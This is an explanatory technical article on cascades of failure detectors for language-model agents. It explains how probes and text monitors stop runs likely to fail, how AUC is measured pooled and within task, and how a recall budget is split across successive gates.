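# Cascades of failure detectors: dividing a monitoring budget across successive checkpoints

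## What a gate does and what it can cost

A cascade of failure detectors is a series of checkpoints in an AI agent's work. At each checkpoint, a detector estimates how likely the agent is to fail at its task. If that likelihood is high enough, the work stops there, which saves the remaining computation. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a link, takes it, and reads the result. Each of these cycles is a round, and a complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure, is a run.

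Many runs fail, and the operator usually finds out only at the end. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite failure rates from 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. Failed runs also tend to use more compute. As Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a software agent may reprocess its whole growing history at every step, so late steps use more compute than early ones. Failed runs also last longer, because the agent loops or explores the same ground again. Stopping a bad run early would therefore avoid the steps that use the most compute. But detectors make mistakes, and a mistaken stop throws away a run that was going to succeed.

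### One run through a gate

A gate is a checkpoint where a detector scores a run in progress and stops it if the score passes a threshold. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built gates for small open models and tested them in environments including WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy an item that matches a request.

Suppose the agent reads its request and types a search. For every word or word fragment of this action, the model computes a long list of internal numbers, called its activations or hidden state. The gate takes the hidden state at the last fragment, from one layer of the network that the researchers chose beforehand, and passes it to a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. This probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into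 a score, the estimated probability of failure. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each round on completed runs with known outcomes.

The gate at round *r* stops a run when the probe's score *f<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) is above the threshold *τ<sub>r</sub>*, where *x* is the hidden state. Stopping saves *C* − *c<sub>r</sub>*, the cost of the full run minus what the agent has already spent. Otherwise, the agent continues to the next round. Ruan and colleagues put gates at the first six rounds, each with its own probe and threshold.

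Probes need access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell a model through an online interface rarely give. Other detectors read only the visible text. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the chance of failure from a coding agent's three latest steps. It checks at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, with the same threshold each time. FailFast, a monitor by Wang and colleagues, has only 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the task description and the last eight steps, and stops a run only after enough checks have gone badly. AgentStop, an earlier system by Pham and colleagues, originally used a single gate, checking each run once at a fixed step no later than the tenth.

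### Four outcomes

A gate can correctly stop a failing attempt or let a successful one continue, and it can also stop a success or let a failure continue. An example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shows all four outcomes. It uses two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. If a detector gave every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a score of 0.9, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded. It would let all ten attempts at the easy task continue, including the one that would fail.

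| | The run would have failed | The run would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate stops it** | Correct stop: 9 runs | False abort: 1 run |
| **The gate lets it continue** | Missed failure: 1 run | Success kept: 9 runs |

A false abort occurs when a gate stops a run that would have succeeded. Here, that run is the agent's one success at the hard task. Success recall is the share of would-be successes that pass every gate and finish, which here is nine out of ten, or 90%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.95, the gate would stop nothing, so success recall would be 100%.

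AUC (AUROC in some papers) measures how well the detector separates failing runs from successful ones, without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random failing run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twenty runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The failing run scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

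That looks like a good detector, but its scores depend only on which task is harder, not on anything that happened in the run. All attempts at the same task get the same score, so its AUC within a task is exactly 0.5. How far real detectors share this weakness is disputed, and much of the case for gates depends on the answer.

A respectable AUC is also a poor guide to how many good runs a gate will stop at a fixed threshold. One version of the StopLoss monitor was tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the same threshold on two coding benchmarks. Liang and colleagues computed its AUC between checks at similar levels of spending, and it was 0.612 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.620 on a part of the costlier SWE-bench Pro. Success recall was 99.0% on Verified but 74.3% on Pro, where the monitor stopped 37 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and 35 of the 69 that would have failed. The cost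 per solved task on Pro still fell by 31%, because total spending fell by about half while the number of solved tasks fell by about a quarter. An operator who needs those tasks solved may not find the saving worthwhile.

The researchers could make counts like these only because they let every run finish, then replayed the records to see where the gates would have stopped each one. An operator with a live gate never sees how a stopped run would have ended, and so can't distinguish false aborts from correct stops unless some of the runs the gate would stop are allowed to finish as a control.

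Papers on this subject use "recall" for two different measures. Ruan and colleagues mean the share of successful runs that the monitor lets continue, while Wang and colleagues mean the share of failing runs that it catches. Wang and colleagues report the share of successful runs stopped by mistake as a false-positive rate, so their "5% FPR" corresponds to a success recall of 95%. At that setting, FailFast had a recall of 30.5% on runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That 30.5% can't be compared with a 90% recall target from Ruan and colleagues, which refers to successful runs. Liang and colleagues use the clearer names "success retention" and "failure capture".

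### Two things called a budget

"Monitoring budget" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the recall budget, which is the share of would-be successes that an operator is willing to lose. An operator who accepts a success recall of 90% can lose a tenth of them, either all at one gate or some at the first round and the rest at the third. Dividing that allowance well is the main problem in designing a cascade.

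The checks themselves also cost money, and with the wrong detector they can cost more than the runs they monitor. Liang and colleagues tested stopping for SWE-bench Verified on 425 coding runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $28.44 to complete. They used a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge that read the recent steps at each check and estimated the chance of failure. Its checks cost $33.20, while the main StopLoss monitor did the same job for $0.44. The judge ranked runs only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.633 against 0.622. Cost per solved task more than doubled with the judge and fell by 4.5% with the small StopLoss monitor.

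FailFast also adds little computation, between 0.1% and 0.6% by Wang and colleagues' estimate. A linear probe should need even less arithmetic, because it reuses numbers that the agent's model already computes. But getting hidden states out of a system that serves a model to users takes extra work, which Ruan and colleagues did not measure.

Where checks cost a fraction of a cent, the recall budget is the one that binds. An operator could afford to look at every round, but every look at which the gate can stop the run is another chance to kill a good one. (With an expensive judge the placing of checks becomes an allocation problem of its own.)

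### Where the cascade comes from

The cascade comes from computer vision. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, wanted to find faces in images at 15 frames per second on an ordinary computer. Their detector moves a small window over the image, at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each window contains a face. Their test images had 507 faces in about 75 million windows, so a method that did the same amount of computation on every window would waste nearly all of it on windows without faces.

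They therefore put 38 classifiers in a row, from very simple to more elaborate. Each classifier compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and each such comparison was a feature. The detector dropped a window as soon as one classifier rejected it. It had 6,061 features but evaluated an average of only 10 per window, because the first two classifiers rejected most windows.

A technical report from the same year, *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001), gives the arithmetic. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the share of faces that stage *i* keeps, and *f<sub>i</sub>* the share of non-faces that it lets through. For a cascade of *K* stages,

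*D* = *d*<sub>1</sub> × *d*<sub>2</sub> × … × *d<sub>K</sub>*  and  *F* = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f<sub>K</sub>*,

where *D* is the share of faces that the whole cascade keeps and *F* the share of non-faces that get through all of it. Take ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and pass 30% of non-faces. Together they keep 0.99<sup>10</sup>, about 90%, of the faces, and pass 0.30<sup>10</sup>, about 6 in a million, of the non-faces. None of the ten is much good alone. The appeal of the design is that small losses of faces pile up slowly while the rejections multiply.

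To carry this over to agents, read "run that would succeed" for "face". *D* is then success recall, and *F* is the share of failing runs that slip past every gate. (Viola and Jones call *F* the false positive rate. In Wang and colleagues' paper the same phrase means good runs stopped, which is the other column again.)

The rule applies to rates measured only on the examples that reach each stage, which is how Viola and Jones define them. Multiplying these rates is correct whether or not the stages make similar mistakes. The result can be wrong if someone instead tests each gate separately on all runs. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two gates that each pass 98% of all successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs and 96% if they reject different ones, and you can't tell which from the separate rates.

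The condition also makes the ten-stage example harder to achieve than it looks, because the tenth stage has to reject 70% of the non-faces that the previous nine passed. Viola and Jones note that these are harder than typical examples, and that later classifiers pass more non-faces when they keep the same share of faces. A cascade of gates has the same problem with its residual failures, the failing runs that earlier gates missed. A later gate can increase the total number caught only by catching some of these.

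### Looking harder and looking later

The face detector is a poor model for a monitor of agents in one respect, because the image is complete before the first stage begins and later stages only examine it more closely. This is a same-evidence cascade, and it saves computation. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers of 20 features each. Accuracy was about the same, and the cascade was nearly ten times faster. If computation were unlimited, there would be little reason to split the detector up, apart from some advantages in training.

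A cascade over an agent's run is a new-evidence cascade. The hidden state that a gate reads at the third round did not exist at the first, since the agent had not yet seen the search results or made its second choice. More computation at the first gate could not have supplied it. Even an operator whose detector uses no computation therefore has to decide when to check, because waiting provides new evidence but lets the run use more computation.

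Agent runs also end on their own, whereas a face must pass all 38 stages before the detector accepts it. In the experiments of Ruan and colleagues, more than a third of runs finished within the first two rounds. A late gate therefore checks only the runs still going. It can wrongly stop fewer runs that would have succeeded than an early gate can, but it can also save less computation.

The two designs can be combined. For instance, a probe that needs little compute could screen the runs at every round, and a judge that needs more compute could read only the runs the probe flags. The judge would then re-examine the same evidence within one gate, and the cascade would still get new evidence only at the next round.

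## When a failing run becomes recognisable

Waiting for a later round is worth the extra computation only if the evidence is better by then, and how quickly it improves varies a lot between agents and tasks. A failure signal matures when a detector that uses only what has happened so far can separate failing runs from successful ones. Researchers track this by computing the detector's AUC at each round, over the runs still going, and seeing where the curve climbs and where it levels off.

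The curve can climb because runs are going wrong, because an old mistake has become easier to see, or because the easy runs have finished and dropped out of the comparison.

### Why the curve rises

In the simplest case, a failing run cannot be recognised yet because the agent has not made its mistake. If two runs of the same task are equally promising until one agent misreads an error message in the fourth round, no detector could tell them apart before then.

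Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when coding runs by the open model Qwen3.6-27B were lost. They rebuilt the state of the software after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue from there several times, and counted how often it succeeded. That share estimates the prefix value

*V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) = Pr(success | *h<sub>t</sub>*),

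the probability of success given *h<sub>t</sub>*, the history of the first *t* steps, and the steps the agent has left. On a failed run, it starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero. Shen and colleagues call the failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion if the loss is more spread out. They also looked for a point of no return, the step from which the chance of success stays below 15% even at the upper end of its confidence interval. All 47 failed runs they studied had one. A gate that stops a run before that point may throw away a fair chance of success, even if the run would in fact have failed.

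A failure can also become visible long after the mistake that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and mark where each error entered. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible, but the agents rarely acted on it.

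*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined where evidence of failure appears in five collections of dialogues and agent runs. Three language models rated how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. They rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run. When evidence appears this late, a late gate performs better because it has more evidence to use, though a better detector might still catch the error early.

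Both sets of labels come from models reading finished runs. Shen and colleagues tested labels of this kind by asking four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measuring whether the chance of success fell at that step. It did not fall at 64 of the 95 steps they tested. Two of the models placed the mistake at a median of 23% of the way through the run, close to the 18% that Wang, Wen and colleagues report, and about half of these two models' labels came before the largest drop in the chance of success. So some "early faults" may be wrong turns from which the agent could still have recovered. Restarting a run can settle this in a way that reading it can't, but Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per run.

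The curve can rise even when the detector's scores don't change. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.7 to ten failing runs and ten quick successes, and 0.3 to ten slow successes. At the first round, it ranks the failing run higher in half of the 200 pairs of a failing and a successful run and ties in the other half, so its AUC is 0.75. Once the quick successes finish and drop out, its AUC is 1. If the quick and slow successes had swapped scores, the AUC would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.5. Comparing the same runs at every round avoids this problem.

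Another mistake is to measure progress as a fraction of the run, because nobody knows the final length while the agent is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata, which had an AUC of 0.630 when it checked runs a quarter of the way through, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that showed it about as much of each run. Final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614. Much of the apparent early signal therefore came from information about how long the run would last.

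### Six agents, six curves

Ruan and colleagues trained probes for three small models in two environments, WebShop and TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts an item by working through recipes. In TextCraft, the signal was already strong at round 1, with an AUC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUC of 0.591 at round 1, but it reached 0.896 at round 3 and later passed 0.92. The WebShop probe for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance until after round 2.

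In WebShop, the agent sees its first search results only after round 1, which may explain the rise in AUC for Qwen3-1.7B. Changes in which runs are still going probably explain less of the rise than in TextCraft, because WebShop runs tend to last longer. But Ruan and colleagues computed each round's AUC over the runs still going at that round, so the curves don't show how much of the rise would remain on a fixed set of runs.

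The Llama curve is harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B produced many invalid actions in WebShop, so Ruan and colleagues gave it stricter format instructions. Its outcomes then depended both on whether it followed the format and on whether it understood the request, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

A fixed rule such as "check at round 1" would therefore suit the two Qwen agents in TextCraft and be nearly useless for Llama in WebShop. An operator has to measure the curve for each agent and environment.

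### Activations against behaviour

Reading hidden states is inconvenient, so it matters whether an operator could get the same signal from outside the model. Ruan and colleagues built a cheap alternative from five numbers:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, which reflects how confident the model was in them
- the same average over earlier rounds
- the number of tokens generated
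- the length of the history
- the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned words such as "error" or "invalid"

This detector was barely better than chance at the first round and became useful around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had already finished. Ruan and colleagues write that the probes at round 1 already matched or beat the best performance this detector eventually reached. This seems inconsistent with the results for the two slow WebShop agents, whose probes were weak at round 1.

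They then swapped the detectors inside an otherwise identical cascade, with a target of 95% success recall. The gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, where the probe saved 41.6% of the generated tokens and the behavioural detector saved 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the five numbers to the activations brought no gain, so the hidden states seem to already contain the information in those numbers.

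The comparison shows that activations beat this particular set of features, which is fairly easy to beat because the behavioural detector never reads what the agent writes, whereas a text monitor such as FailFast does. In coding runs, even simple features can outperform activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared activation probes for the model Laguna-XS.2 with a baseline of three measures of the run's length so far. The baseline's AUC was higher by 0.03 to 0.09 after one, three, five and ten turns.

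### The run or the task

Two of these studies use ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household. Baidya and colleagues had models rate the turns in failed runs, and the first turn rated highly relevant came, on average, 69% of the way through. Ruan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.815 for an early probe of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. The probe may be detecting trouble in a run long before it becomes visible, or it may only be recognising a hard task. The comparison is loose, because the two studies' agents may behave differently.

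An ordinary AUC can't distinguish these. It is a pooled AUC, which compares failing and successful runs from all tasks together. The alternative is within-task AUC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues connect the two with a formula:

*A*<sub>pool</sub> = *w* × *A*<sub>within</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *A*<sub>cross</sub>.

Here *w* is the share of all failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model, and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is the AUC over the remaining pairs.

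The earlier two-task example, which uses issues from the web framework Django, shows how the formula works. Of its 100 pairs, 18 are from the same task, nine from the easy one and nine from the hard one. All 18 are ties, so *A*<sub>within</sub> is 0.500. The other 82 pairs compare the two tasks, and the detector ranks 81 of them correctly, so *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.988. Pooled AUC is then 0.18 × 0.500 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900.

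With only two tasks, *w* is 18%. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because each new task adds a few same-task pairs and many more pairs with other tasks. In the Laguna-XS.2 data, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, *w* is about 0.07%. If a detector went from guessing to perfect on same-task pairs alone, its pooled AUC would rise by about 0.0003. A detector that recognises failing runs would also do better on pairs from different tasks, so a high pooled AUC doesn't rule out run-level skill, but it isn't evidence for it either.

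### What remains within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the within-task AUC of a failure detector on several large collections of repeated attempts. One collection has about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models using the SWE-agent framework. The detector uses features of the first turns of each run, such as message length, error words, repetition and the text itself.

| Turns seen | Runs still going | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
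|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Within a task, the signal is almost absent at first and then grows. More than half of the runs have ended by turn 20, so the growth could come from a change in which runs remain. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the 63,657 runs that reached at least ten turns. On this fixed set, within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Some run-level signal therefore grows as runs proceed, although this test doesn't show whether the agents made their mistakes late or evidence of earlier mistakes accumulated.

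Nothing similar happened on SWE-rebench, a larger set of coding tasks. Across 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, while pooled AUC was between 0.660 and 0.672. The researchers reran the Llama analysis with the eight features used on SWE-rebench, and its curve moved by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't seem to explain the difference.

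Hidden states did little better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two models, at four layers and after one, three, five and ten turns. Average within-task AUC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one configuration, with an AUC of 0.551 on the Qwen model, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The probes could extract other information from the activations, identifying the code repository almost perfectly and estimating the length of the run so far. For Laguna-XS.2, the data ruled out a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a smaller effect such as 0.53.

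This is the most direct challenge to the early signal that Ruan and colleagues report, but the two settings differ. A coding agent often spends its first turns looking around the repository. Coding runs in Shen and colleagues' experiments averaged 61 steps, so ten turns would be about a sixth of a run. A TextCraft run may be over in two rounds, and its first action may already decide the outcome. A weak signal after one turn of coding therefore doesn't show that the signal is weak after one round of crafting.

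Failures may also be harder to predict in larger or more capable models. Across 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of agent tasks in ten domains, within-task AUC was lower for more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.662. The weakest model's failures were fairly predictable, with a within-task AUC of 0.832, while the two strongest models had 0.444 and 0.490. These individual values are rough because the benchmark has fewer than 60 same-task pairs per model on average. The Llama runs showed a similar pattern after ten turns, with a within-task AUC of 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

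Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call this an association because the models differ in more than capability. If it holds generally, it helps Ruan and colleagues, whose agents had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, but it also means an operator can't assume that a much stronger agent will give a similar signal.

### The same pattern in mathematical reasoning

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found a similar gap in models that solve maths problems without tools or an environment. In the main test, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to an earlier published result. Bulut then applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, and its AUC fell to 0.496. The within-problem AUC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points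 tested, up to 512 tokens.

A predictor can reach a high pooled AUC without reading the attempt or even the question. Bulut scored each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and this score reached a pooled AUC of 0.873. Most problems had only one other attempt.

The maths probe's pooled AUC fell from 0.849 at four tokens to 0.586 at 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onwards. The set of attempts stayed the same up to 128 tokens, so the fall wasn't caused by attempts dropping out. Bulut suggests that the hidden state still reflects the question just after the prompt and that this trace fades as the model writes. If so, a detector that is strong at the start deserves more suspicion than one that becomes strong later. This would apply more to the TextCraft probes than to the WebShop ones, although a first round of TextCraft contains a complete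 action, not just four tokens.

### What splitting by task can rule out

Ruan and colleagues split their data by task, so that a probe never scored a run of a task from its training data. This prevents a probe from appearing accurate just because it has memorised which tasks usually fail, such as a particular shopping request.

The probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. In TextCraft that might be a long chain of recipes, and in WebShop a request with many conditions. If the hidden state reflects such features, the probe will give high scores to new tasks that share them, whatever the agent does. Difficulty often transfers this way. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent had taken a step. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also split their own data by task and still found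 the gap between pooled and within-task AUC.

A probe that improves over successive rounds may still be detecting properties of the task rather than the quality of the attempt. Whether the shop stocks a suitable item is a property of the task, but the agent finds it out only by searching. The WebShop probe could therefore improve between rounds 1 and 3 only because the hidden state contains more information about the task.

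Ruan and colleagues already had the data to test this. They ran each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times, and their probes scored every run at each gated round it reached. They could have taken the tasks with both successes and failures and counted how often the failing run had the higher score. Instead, the AUCs they report almost entirely compare runs from different tasks. When every task has the same number of attempts, *w* can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks, which is 1% for the 100 TextCraft tasks and 0.5% for the 200 WebShop tasks.

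A formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use gives an idea of how sensitive the test would have been. If a detector has no run-level signal, its within-task AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

*σ* = √( Σ *P<sub>u</sub>N<sub>u</sub>*(*P<sub>u</sub>* + *N<sub>u</sub>* + 1) / 12 ) / Σ *P<sub>u</sub>N<sub>u</sub>*,

where *P<sub>u</sub>* and *N<sub>u</sub>* are the numbers of failed and successful runs of task *u*. Suppose that half of the TextCraft tasks had four of each. Then *σ* is about 0.031. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a test can reliably detect a departure of 2.8*σ*, so a within-task AUC of 0.59 or more would have stood out. With fewer mixed tasks, the test would be less sensitive. It could not have found an effect as small as 0.51, but a probe that kept anything like its pooled 0.86 would have been unmistakable.

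Whether a probe mostly detects hard tasks matters for the design of a cascade, even if the savings are the same. Such a probe might do nearly as well before the run begins, and a later gate that detects the same tasks would add little.

### The case for a later signal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found some such information in the Llama agents' runs, and they don't claim that runs contain none. With Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, behavioural features performed near chance within a task at early turns but reached 0.656 on complete runs. By then there is nothing left to stop, so what matters is how much of this signal appears while the agent still has work to do.

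FailFast assumes that failing runs can be recognised early enough for stopping them to save tokens. Wang and colleagues trained the monitor partly on pairs of a successful and a failed run of the same task, matched by how far each had got. Difficulty is equal within a pair, so the monitor can learn to rank the two runs only from what the agent did. It never stops a run in the first 20 steps, out of a maximum of 100. At the 5% false-positive target, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agents, with the highest saving for Qwen3.6-27B. Part of the saving comes from the length of failed runs, since a control that looked only at the number of steps saved 11.4% for the same agent.

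That difference suggests that the monitor detects something useful beyond length. This signal may not be specific to the run, because Wang and colleagues measured savings across all tasks together, and the monitor also receives the task description. In its training, the paired comparisons had only a quarter of the weight of ordinary success-or-failure prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained directly on same-task pairs. For the Llama agents, this raised within-task AUC only to 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 after one, three and five turns, which suggests that the wrong training goal doesn't fully explain the detector's early weakness.

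Bulut tried something similar with the maths problems, subtracting each problem's average hidden state to remove most of what identifies the problem. A probe trained on the remainder had a within-problem AUC of 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failing attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model answered without reasoning first. So a recognisable way of failing can show up early, even when the average signal is close to zero.

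The restarts by Shen and colleagues are the strongest evidence that runs of the same task diverge as they proceed. Their agent began each of the 47 failed runs with a fair chance of success and lost it at some point during the run. A detector that tracked this chance would, by definition, have a run-level signal. It is unclear whether a detector that uses little compute could track it, because strong language models that read the complete record mostly failed to identify the step where the chance fell.

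The same experiment also shows how many failures call for such a detector. Shen and colleagues ran 150 coding tasks eight times each. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. It succeeded in 68% of all attempts, so about 384 failed, and those 28 tasks account for 224 of the failures, or 58%. A detector that recognised only these tasks could stop all 224 runs at the first step without stopping any successful ones. Another 84 failures came from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times out of eight. Difficulty alone is a poor predictor of failure on those tasks, so a gate has to wait until the run itself shows signs of failure.

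## Why two gates can beat one, and when they cannot

A detector might recognise attempts at hopeless tasks from the first step, but other failures only once the run has gone wrong. A single gate at the start misses most of these later failures, while a single gate halfway through lets the hopeless runs use half of their compute first. Two gates could catch both kinds of failure, but they share one recall budget, so each would-be success stopped at the early gate leaves one fewer that the late gate can stop.

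### An example with two gates

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, each of which uses 10 units of compute if it finishes. Half would fail and half would succeed. Gate A checks each run after 1 unit, when 9 remain, and gate B checks it after 4 units, when 6 remain. The operator accepts the loss of 50 of the 500 successes, which is a success recall of 90%. The checks themselves cost nothing. (All the numbers are invented.)

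With the whole budget at A, the gate catches 210 failures and aborts 50 successes. Stopping these 260 runs saves 260 × 9 = 2,340 units, or 23.4% of the total. With the whole budget at B, the gate has more evidence and catches 380 failures with the same 50 false aborts, which saves 430 × 6 = 2,580 units, or 25.8%. If the budget is split so that A aborts 20 successes and B aborts 30, A catches 160 failures and B catches another 230. The cascade then saves 180 × 9 + 260 × 6 = 3,180 units, or 31.8%.

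| Policy | Successes lost | Failures caught | Compute saved, all stopped runs | Compute saved, failing runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 210 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| B alone | 50 | 380 | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| A, then B | 20 + 30 | 160 + 230 | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The last column excludes false aborts. Stopping a good run at A saves 9 units but loses a solved task, and few operators would call that a saving. Ruan and colleagues include it because they add up the remaining computation of every stopped run. In the example, false aborts account for 4.5 of A's 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for B and 3.6 for the cascade. The usual measure therefore somewhat favors early gates, although the three policies rank the same in both columns.

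The cascade catches only ten more failures than B does alone, and those ten account for 60 units of its 600-unit lead. The other 540 units come from timing, with 480 from catching 160 failures three units sooner and 60 from making 20 of the false aborts sooner.

### What the gain depends on

Timing matters only if the early gate comes well before the late one. If A also had only 6 units left to save, the cascade would save 26.4%, and its lead over B would shrink from 6 percentage points to 0.6.

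Some failures must also be hard to recognise at A. Within the budget of 50 successes, A catches 210 failures and B catches 380, so there is a reason to wait for B. If the operator could catch all 380 at A, stopping them there would save three more units on each.

The gain also requires each gate to catch the most failures per false abort while its threshold is still high. An operator sets a gate by lowering its threshold from the top of the scale, so the gate first stops the runs with the highest failure scores. At A, the first 20 false aborts come with 160 caught failures, or eight each. The next 30 come with only 50, fewer than two each. With two gates, the operator can stop lowering A's threshold after the first 20 and allow the remaining false aborts at the other gate, where the first few also come with many caught failures.

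Most useful detectors have a curve of this shape, but it isn't guaranteed. If a probe gives its highest scores to some unusual but successful way of working, the first false aborts at that gate come with almost no caught failures. An operator can check for this by plotting failures caught against successes lost on recorded runs.

Finally, the late gate, B, must catch enough of the failures that A misses. Suppose that B alone, at a threshold that loses 30 successes, would catch 330 failures. Behind A it catches only 230, because A has already stopped 100 of those runs. Adding A's 160 to B's 330 would give 490 failures, but this counts 100 of them twice. Testing each gate separately on all runs and adding up the catches leads to this mistake, which always makes the cascade look better than it is.

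### Each lost success is lost once

A stopped run never reaches another gate. Each success that the cascade loses is therefore lost at exactly one gate, the first that stops it. Let *ℓ<sub>r</sub>* be the share of all would-be successes that gate *r* is the first to stop, and let *D* be success recall. For *K* gates,

1 − *D* = *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ℓ<sub>K</sub>*.

In the example, A loses 20 of the 500 successes and B loses 30, so together they lose 4% + 6% = 10%. This sum is exact no matter how similar the gates' mistakes are.

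This agrees with the product rule from face detection. If *d<sub>r</sub>* is the share of successes reaching gate *r* that pass it, then

*ℓ<sub>r</sub>* = *d*<sub>1</sub> × … × *d*<sub>*r*−1</sub> × (1 − *d<sub>r</sub>*).

*Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of 15 stages that each keep 99.5% of the faces they receive, and together keep 0.995<sup>15</sup>, or about 93%. The losses can also be added. The first stage loses 0.5% of all faces, the fifteenth loses about 0.47% because it receives fewer, and the 15 losses add up to about 7.2%. The sum is easier to budget with because every gate's loss is in the same unit, so an operator can allow one fewer lost success at one gate and one more at another.

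That unit has to be a share of all successes, including those that finish before a late gate. If 200 of the 500 successes finished before B, B could stop about one in ten of the successes that reach it and lose only 30. Ruan and colleagues set each gate's target as a share of the successes still running there, so the same target means losing fewer successes at a late round than at an early one.

If A stops a success that B would also have stopped, the loss moves from B to A and the total loss stays the same. A second gate that repeats the first one's mistakes therefore reduces recall very little. It probably repeats many of the first one's catches as well, which would make it of little use.

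### Where the next lost success should go

Let *S*(*b*<sub>A</sub>, *b*<sub>B</sub>) be the compute saved when A may lose *b*<sub>A</sub> successes and B may lose *b*<sub>B</sub>. The operator wants the largest *S* with *b*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub> no greater than 50. If one more lost success at A would save more than B would give up by losing one fewer, the operator should move it to A. At the best split, no such move helps:

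∂*S*/∂*b*<sub>A</sub> = ∂*S*/∂*b*<sub>B</sub> = *λ*.

The last lost success yields the same saving, *λ*, at every open gate. A gate should stay closed if even its first lost success would yield a saving of less than *λ*.

When the whole budget is used at A, the last 30 lost successes come with 50 failures, so stopping them all saves (50 + 30) × 9 = 720 units, or 24 per lost success. Allowing those 30 lost successes at B instead, behind a stricter A, saves 260 × 6 = 1,560 units, or 52 per lost success, which is more than twice as much.

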